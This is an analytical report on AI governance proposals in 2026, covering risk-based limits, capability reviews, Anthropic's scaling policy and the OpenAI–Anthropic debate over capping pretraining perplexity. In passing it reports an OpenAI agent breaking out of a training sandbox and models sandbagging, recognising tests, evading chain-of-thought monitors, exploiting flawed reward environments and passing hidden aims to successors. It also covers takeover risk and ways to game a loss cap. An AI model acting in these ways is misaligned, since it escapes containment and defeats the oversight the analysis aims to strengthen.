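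A standard might also reward developers for working more safely. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it, including how carefully they train a model and how well they can see what happens inside it. Two runs with the same compute can therefore carry very different risks, and a compute limit may favour the more dangerous one. Suppose a safer training method needs ten times as much compute to reach the same ability. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer who used it could get no further than a rival who spent 10^23 FLOP on the ordinary method. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would reverse this incentive, giving companies a reason to agree on less efficient but safer algorithms, such as by avoiding long chains of reasoning that people cannot interpret.

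Developers gain from better safeguards only under a standard that judges risk. A ban based on dangerous capabilities alone would stop a careful developer and a careless one at the same point. But such a ban is easier to assess, because the assessor has to find out what a model can do but not how well the developer would control it.

Some supporters compare this kind of assessment to aviation safety. Amodei wants the government to require technical tests of frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving government the power to prevent or discourage the deployment of any model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe, but this would not stop a company from training such a model or using it internally. Unlike an airliner, which can't harm passengers until it carries them, a model can cause trouble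 while its developer is still training it. In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). For a training ban to prevent such incidents, the assessor has to act earlier than an aviation regulator would.

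### How a capability review works

A review starts with a written description of the ability that matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains four such descriptions. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new kinds of weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and systems that could automate research. These descriptions are fairly detailed, but an assessor still has to use judgment in applying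 them, for instance to decide how much help is "significant".

The assessor then has to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. In its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before October 2024 left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These techniques can make a large difference. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). If a user can recognise the successful attempt, 88% is the better guide to what the model makes possible. The assessor must judge how many attempts a real attacker would make and how much skill they would have.

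A company might also train its models to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model on the kind of task being tested and seeing whether its performance jumps. Auditors could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

Assessors can't ask novices to build a real biological weapon, so they have to use safer tasks and judge how well these represent the real one. They also have to decide how long a result stays valid. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that a passing result would still hold after the company scaled the model up. Anthropic later conceded that it could not make such predictions with confidence using its techniques, and that it had relied on observation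 and rough estimates instead. This is a serious problem for a pause, because an assessor who rules before training starts has to make the same kind of prediction.

The assessor then compares the results with the threshold. This can be hard even when the threshold contains a number, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company as a whole can also meet it, if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

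*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of this test. The company reported in August 2026 that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's illustration, that would be about a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

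On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. Allowing forecasts is also sensible because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders cannot check most of the basis for its decision.

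Other numerical thresholds leave similar questions open. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would let the government block models that threaten more than a set amount of damage or number of casualties.

| Number in the threshold | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Models replace research staff at a cost within a factor of 5 | Whether the models' work is as good as the staff's |
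| AI progress at double the baseline rate | How fast progress would have been without help from AI |
| More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | What people would do with the model, and how much harm would follow |

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer can still make a safety case, which argues that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains something close to a safety case for the danger that its models might sabotage the company's work. It rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the known faults in their behaviour would do little expected harm, and that Anthropic has thought of the important threats. The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

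An assessor weighing such a case has to check each claim and judge how much the evidence overlaps. Anthropic concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and supports this with four further claims, in two of which it goes only as far as "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately good pieces of evidence can justify a confident conclusion if they are independent, but several might fail together if the models can tell when someone is testing them. Two competent assessors could disagree about how much the evidence overlaps.

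A standard based on capability or risk requires someone to judge whether a developer has met it. Under its current policy, Anthropic makes that judgment itself and seeks comments from outside reviewers. It thinks a better system would have third parties determine which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough. The law would also have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which would put the burden of proof on them. If the assessor had to prove danger instead, most training runs with inconclusive evidence would go ahead.

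A company whose training run is forbidden will want to appeal. The AI Futures Project provides for appeals only over how much safety researchers may redact from their published work, so a legal pause would need a broader procedure. A court could check whether the assessors followed the rules, or a second panel could weigh the evidence again. The developer should not be able to continue the run during an appeal, because it might finish the forbidden model before the ruling. Since a company will never appeal its own approval, drafters would also have to decide whether outsiders can challenge one.

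### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would go further and limit the risk that each company creates through all its operations, including training and internal use of its models. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the risk from a company's operations over an upcoming period, such as a month. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and compare it with the limit.

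Even the choice of how to weight the assessors' estimates could decide the outcome. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.4%, 0.8% and 2.4%. With equal weights the average is 1.2%, which breaks a 1% limit. If the most worried assessor has a weight of 20% and the others 40% each, the average is 0.96% and the company may continue. Using the same weights for every company prevents officials from adjusting them to favour one, but they still have to choose the weights.

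The project's suggested limit, roughly 1% a month, comes from an illustration. In it, assessors expect 18 months, at full speed, between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They estimate a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if nobody slows down, and think regulation could reduce this to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months.

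Dividing 40% by 54 gives 0.74% a month. This slightly understates the permissible risk, because each month's risk matters only if the world has got through the earlier months. If every company-month carries the same risk r, then keeping the total at 40% requires

(1 − r)^54 = 0.60, so r = 1 − 0.60^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%

which the project rounds to 1%. A limit of exactly 1% would allow a total of about 42%. The full-speed estimate of 75% works out at about 2.5% per company-month, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by more than half.

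The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that progress takes 18 months, as it would at full speed, and the limit is supposed to slow companies down. If the same progress took three years and each of the three companies stayed at 1% a month, the total risk would be about 66%, close to the 75% the limit was meant to avoid. Keeping the total to 40% over three years would require a monthly limit of about 0.47%. Adding companies also raises the total, which would be about 60% for five companies over the original 18 months. A government that adopted a monthly limit would therefore also need a limit on total risk, and would have to divide that total among companies and months again whenever the timetable or the number of companies changed.

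The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% enormously high, comparing it with the FAA's limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread over the 730 hours in a month, a 1% risk is nearly 14,000 times that rate, and the harm would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the project thinks companies might find 1% very hard to achieve. They would probably need plans for a training run that produced a much more capable model than they expected, or for models that tried to get unmonitored access to a data centre. They would also have to convince assessors that they would follow those plans. For a company that couldn't do this, the limit would amount to a pause on the risky work.

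Despite these problems, the project considers a well-run version ideal. A limit on risk could adjust to the evidence, while a limit on research compute would stay constant. Companies could advance while they had good evidence of safety, and would be slowed more as the danger grew, when stronger AI systems could also help with safety research. A risk limit would also reward specific precautions. If a company caught a model trying to pass its hidden aims to its successor, the best response would be to withdraw the model and find out what had gone wrong. Assessors could lower their risk estimates if the company did this, whereas under a compute limit it would gain nothing by doing so.

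The project is less confident that anyone could run the system well. The system depends on assessors who can produce accurate numbers, and existing outside assessments, such as METR's, do not quantify risk. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. The assessors would also have trouble estimating the harm done when a rival steals a model or learns from its outputs, and a limit on near-term risk might give companies too little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

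Assessors would need to agree on what counts as a takeover. More than a billion deaths would be an unmistakable sign, but by then governments would probably have lost the power to respond. An early sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, would leave time to act but is vaguer and harder to agree on. According to the project, a badly run version of this approach could also crowd out limits that are harder to game.

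### Bans that name no number

Some prominent proposals set no numerical limit and don't say who would assess capability or risk. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement's short, general text probably made it easier for people with such different politics to sign.

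The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, since the ban stays in place while scientists disagree. It is much less helpful to a developer deciding whether a particular training run is lawful. Most models fall clearly outside the ban, but nobody knows in advance which run would produce the first one inside it. The conditions for ending the ban are also standards, so someone would have to decide which scientists count, how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows, and whether public support in one country is enough. The Institute could leave these questions open because it wanted to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but negotiators drafting a treaty would have to answer them.

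*People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposes shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Altman and Brockman's reason, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match what people want, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This supports limiting capability as well as risk, because it applies even when a developer has succeeded at alignment.

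OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure but doesn't propose a value for the limit. As Constantin points out, the essay doesn't name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a company that broke the limit. It ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a standard that someone will need to apply. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. The second condition could cause trouble if people become more capable mainly by using AI, because better AI would then loosen the limits on itself.

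Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, called the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes their immediate effect, since no company has to stop anything until someone sets a threshold. The principles would still matter if governments or companies adopted them, because a developer would need to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. But without an agreed judge, each company would decide for itself whether it had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

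### When to move from principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) contrasts the principle that AI systems should be safe and secure with a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. The rule gives developers more certainty and is easier and cheaper to enforce, but a company could complete every required test and ignore a danger that the protocol didn't cover. A principle suits a regulator that doesn't yet know exactly what developers should do.

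Schuett and co-authors would start with principles because the field is still immature. The case for rules should therefore grow as researchers learn more about the risks and developers settle on methods that work. Schuett and co-authors also urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly. A regulator with few experts could neither supervise companies under broad principles nor write good rules to replace them.

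A capability review can make some requirements more specific than others. Officials could fix from the start how often developers must test, what access assessors receive and what companies must publish, while leaving the quality of a safety case to the assessor's judgment. If assessors found over several years that no model with a certain test result ever had an adequate safety case, officials could turn that result into a fixed limit. Because this approach depends on learning from repeated decisions, it would work poorly for the rarest and most dangerous training runs, where the first wrong decision might be irreversible.

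### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has become less specific over time. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

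Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The current version, from July 2026, therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic has made some further commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

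Anthropic plans to maintain its filters, access controls and security for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds, it will extend similar protections to more uses. It will report on the abilities and behaviour of models that might sabotage important work, and on its monitoring of them. At the threshold for automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment and safeguards. None of these measures halts training. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when the policy does not require it.

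People still disagree about how much the company had previously promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay deployment or development "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The commenter thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same description mentioned escape clauses and the possibility that commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone. A fixed limit can have escape clauses too, but this disagreement was about whether the basic duty to stop depended on what competitors did.

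Anthropic has also begun to doubt that thresholds for individual models are enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company said policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how fast development proceeds. The threshold it met in November already measures pace, but meeting it did not require Anthropic to slow down. The company said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay as a voluntary step.

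## The proposal to cap perplexity, a measured result of training

A perplexity cap, like a compute limit, would fix a number in advance, but the number would measure the result of training rather than its inputs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the best-known case for the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a start. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

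### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads some text and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a researcher looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher feeds in the first three words and checks how likely the model thought "chocolate" was. After repeating this for all N tokens of a test text, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability p and averages the results. That average is the cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

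loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a very short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92. Their average, the loss, is about 1.0, which gives a perplexity of about 2.7. This is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower both the loss and the perplexity. Participants in the debate mostly use the loss, which they often call log-perplexity.

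Pachocki cares about this number because prediction and compression are equivalent tasks. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a program that assigns high probability to the tokens that appear can store a text in very little space. Pachocki thinks most methods in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge body of text. If that is right, loss measures the source of a model's general ability, while benchmarks measure particular uses of it.

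The proposal measures the loss of the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning. A developer can calculate this loss repeatedly during pretraining and stop before crossing a cap, which is an advantage over an index score for the finished model. The developer can also use scaling laws to forecast the loss, though less exactly than it can calculate a run's compute. But an inspector would have to run the model on a test text, so verifying a perplexity cap requires more access than counting chips.

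### OpenAI's curve and Pachocki's limits

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column is e^(−loss), an average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

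| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The window is Pachocki's forecast, extrapolated from recent progress. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and thinks companies may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them, which would weaken the methods companies now use to check alignment.

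Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which inspect the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An industry standard would specify the first limit and what developers had to achieve before exceeding it, and later limits would follow the same pattern. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

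*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI paper that Pachocki co-wrote, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down. A monitor that reads the written reasoning would then miss more of the model's reasoning. This links perplexity to one particular danger more closely than a general argument about "more capable" models would. The same study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which a cap on pretraining loss would not prevent. The researchers call both of their measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model.

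Pachocki's proposal combines a rule with a standard. The perplexity figure would determine where developers had to stop, but someone would have to judge when a new monitoring method was good enough for them to continue. That judgment would need an assessor, a test and a burden of proof, just as a safety case does.

### Loss per token depends on the tokens

On the day Pachocki published his proposal, David Manheim objected that companies cut text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A limit that ignored this difference would have made Anthropic look much closer to the forbidden level than it was.

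Splitting words into smaller tokens lowers the average loss per token because the later pieces are easy to guess. Suppose a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. As a single token, the word adds 1.39 to the total loss. If the developer splits it into "choc" and "olate", the model might give "choc" a probability of 0.25 and then "olate" a probability of 1. The word still adds 1.39 to the total, but this is spread over two tokens, so the average falls to 0.69 even though the model has learned nothing new.

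Tokens also differ between models from the same company. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 uses about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. OpenAI changed its tokens again with GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the concern that the published curve may not correct for this.

Researchers can remove the effect by measuring the loss against the length of the original text. A byte is a unit of stored text, roughly one letter in English. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it into bits per token, and dividing again by the average number of bytes in a token gives

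bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

In a hypothetical example, Company A's model has a loss of 0.90 and its tokens average 4 bytes. Company B's model has a loss of 0.75 and its tokens average 3 bytes.

Company A: 0.90 / (0.693 × 4) ≈ 0.325 bits per byte

Company B: 0.75 / (0.693 × 3) ≈ 0.361 bits per byte

Company B has the lower loss, but its model predicts the text less well and would need about 11% more space to store it. A cap that forbade any loss below 0.80 per token would stop Company B and let Company A continue. To hold both companies to the same standard, an agreement that set Company A's limit at 0.70 would have to set Company B's at 0.525.

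Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied to Manheim that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Manheim still thought that people making a good-faith effort at a common rule shouldn't leave it to others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. That complaint would be stronger if OpenAI had proposed a number.

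Choosing the test text is harder than choosing the units. Code and fiction differ in how predictable they are, so a loss of 0.80 on one company's code may not mean the same as 0.80 on another's, even in bits per byte. For this reason, Kaplan compares only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves, not their heights. A binding limit would need a common text that no company had used in training. An outside body would probably hold the text and would have to replace it whenever it leaked.

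The AI researcher Toby Ord has criticised OpenAI's use of code for a related reason. Newer models train on more code, so their losses on code may fall faster than their general ability rises. Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might result from how it was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. Later work on open models, described below, suggests that the choice of code matters less than Ord feared, at least if the test combines several sources.

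### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's main evidence is a comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
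| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet similarly had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Much of the improvement at constant loss comes from reinforcement learning, and a measurement taken before reinforcement learning begins can't include that gain.

Kaplan summarises this by saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model with very low loss is probably capable, so a cap would rarely stop a weak model. But a cap's designers also need to know that every model they permit is safe enough, and a middling loss doesn't show that. The cap is therefore under-inclusive, meaning it can permit models it should stop. OpenAI's history suggests how much capability a cap could miss. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that loss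 barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted most of OpenAI's other models from that period.

The table also contains some evidence in Pachocki's favour. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, and neither was a reasoning model like o1 and o3. Loss may rank models quite well when they have had similar post-training, but a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to change its post-training.

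Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, explains that a company could change its training so that a model's loss gets worse but its capability doesn't. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives every token with that letter a probability of zero.

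A developer could inflate a model's measured loss without making it infinite. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to each token in a group that makes up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens now has a loss of 20.7 instead of about 0.7. The average rises by 0.01 × 20, or 0.20, so the model appears to have a loss of 0.90, close to that of GPT-4o. The developer could restore the tokens' normal probabilities during post-training.

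An auditor who checked the loss on each token would spot this trick immediately. It would be harder to object to a developer who left a certain kind of text out of pretraining and added it later, since companies have ordinary reasons for changing the order of their data. A cap gives a company a reason to make its model look worse, whereas the usual worry with benchmarks is that a company will train on the test to make its model look better. An auditor would therefore have to look for evidence of something like sandbagging.

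Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers caps on research compute, also expects companies to find ways to raise perplexity while losing little of the abilities they care about. Manheim agrees that a company could easily sabotage its result on a known dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also describes perplexity as gameable, but less so than a promise to write a viable safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete measurement. Training compute is harder to game than perplexity, because cutting compute weakens the model, while a company may be able to disguise a model's loss and give up almost nothing.

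Finally, Kaplan thinks a cap would push companies towards riskier training, because if they couldn't improve the pretrained model, they would do more reinforcement learning on it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's work. If the scoring has a flaw, a model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. More reinforcement learning could also make models better at controlling their written reasoning, as Pachocki's colleagues found. In that case, the cap would make its monitoring milestone harder to reach.

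It is unclear how much weight this last objection deserves. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Kaplan describes his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says that nobody yet has a firm science of alignment. Companies are also expanding reinforcement learning without any cap, because it works. A cap would make them rely on it more, but nobody has measured how much more, or how much danger that would add. A drafter could also limit post-training, though perplexity would not help define that limit.

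Kaplan would keep sharing loss data and also track the finished model's score on a capability index. He would test directly whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public can't use. Anthropic had already begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

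These measures would capture much of what perplexity misses. An index score would have put o3 above GPT-4.5, and a test of evasion is much closer than perplexity to what Pachocki fears. But these measures are harder to turn into a limit that is clear to everyone. Capability indices have errors too, and the measure of research speed needs an estimated baseline, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. Kaplan's list is better suited to tracking danger than to setting a rule that lets a developer know in advance which run is illegal.

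### How much progress a cap would leave

Kaplan's examples show that a model's capability can differ from what its loss would predict, but not how large the difference usually is. Vladimir Ivanov, at the research group Aether, estimated this for open models, whose weights anyone can download. He collected every open reasoning model that had a public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and an available base model (the version before post-training), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. The 19 models dated from January 2025 to July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights.

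Ivanov measured the base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. He adjusted the losses so that they didn't depend on how each model cuts up text, which supports the OpenAI staff's claim that this is feasible. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in score among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So among open models, roughly half the speed of progress remained after he accounted for better pretraining loss.

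The formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The result hardly changed when Ivanov used only code or only web text, so he thinks OpenAI's reliance on code may not matter much. Results from individual datasets were less consistent. The estimate changed more when he restricted the analysis to one company's models, though 52% stayed within the error range each time.

If the estimate held for frontier companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Over two years, models under the cap would gain about 13.8 points, slightly more than the open frontier gained in one year. The cap would slow progress rather than pause it, and Ivanov thinks the slowdown might be the right amount. A government that used the cap to keep models below a dangerous level of ability would have to tighten it regularly, or accept that models would reach that level later.

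Ivanov is unsure that the estimate applies to closed models. His data come from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a cap, they could improve models only through post-training and extra computing while a model answers, so they would put far more money and talent into those methods. That could push the figure above 52%. The figure could also fall, because post-training might run out of easy gains when nobody can improve the underlying model. Ivanov's estimate also assumes that companies comply honestly, since he did not study whether they could inflate their perplexities.

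Ivanov's scores and Kaplan's aren't on the same scale. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added many private tests, and that there are only sparse links between the two sets of results. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 therefore can't be converted into years of Ivanov's trend.

The relationship between loss and ability may also be changing. The losses of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but capability indices show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone confirms this explanation or finds a better one, nobody can be confident that a given drop in loss will bring the same gain in ability next year as it did last year.

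### A fixed number on a result is still a fixed number

A perplexity cap shares two faults with a limit on training compute. It can stop the wrong model, as GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate, and it gradually becomes out of date as post-training improves, just as a compute limit does when algorithms improve.

Officials would also have to choose the number without knowing which abilities it would permit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges: comparing results across companies, accounting for advances outside pretraining, relating perplexity to tests that anyone can act on, and not knowing the lowest achievable loss. Even a perfect model couldn't predict all text, so loss can't fall to zero, but no one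 knows how low it can go. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 might therefore be a small or a large part of the improvement still possible.

Defenders of perplexity mostly compare it with raw compute, and they have a good case. Suppose researchers make pretraining three times as efficient every year. After two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that once needed 9 × 10^24, and a compute limit would still allow it. A perplexity cap would stop the run at the same loss as before, however little compute the developer had used to reach it. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, called perplexity a much better direction than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to drive much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural measure for many possible limits.

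An example in Kaplan's essay supports the case for capping perplexity. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A compute limit at that figure would have allowed those models, while Anthropic's loss curve showed the improvement in pretraining. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, which is a reason to limit it but not to use it as a measure of what a model can do.

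*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has also remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Once models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the score can't separate a strong model from a stronger one, but perplexity can still fall. It is therefore valuable for tracking progress, even if it is too easy to manipulate to serve as the only limit.

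Larsen and colleagues reach a similar judgement about a simple version of the cap, in which companies would train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, and would include it in a larger set of limits. Under such a freeze, each company could measure itself against its own best model on its own text, so nobody would have to compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's. But the freeze would also keep every company in its current position relative to the others. Those behind would probably ask for permission to catch up to a common level, and the negotiators would then need shared test text and units, which a company-by-company freeze does not require.

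## Whether an input limit keeps tracking risk

A limit on training compute goes out of date faster than a perplexity cap, because it misses improvements in pretraining as well as in post-training. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a limit that was strict when it was signed becomes lax even if every developer obeys it. Officials can lower the limit to account for these improvements, but that doesn't stop a developer from deliberately evading it by presenting one run as two.

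### How fast a fixed limit loosens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year, a limit of L has to fall after t years to

L / g^t

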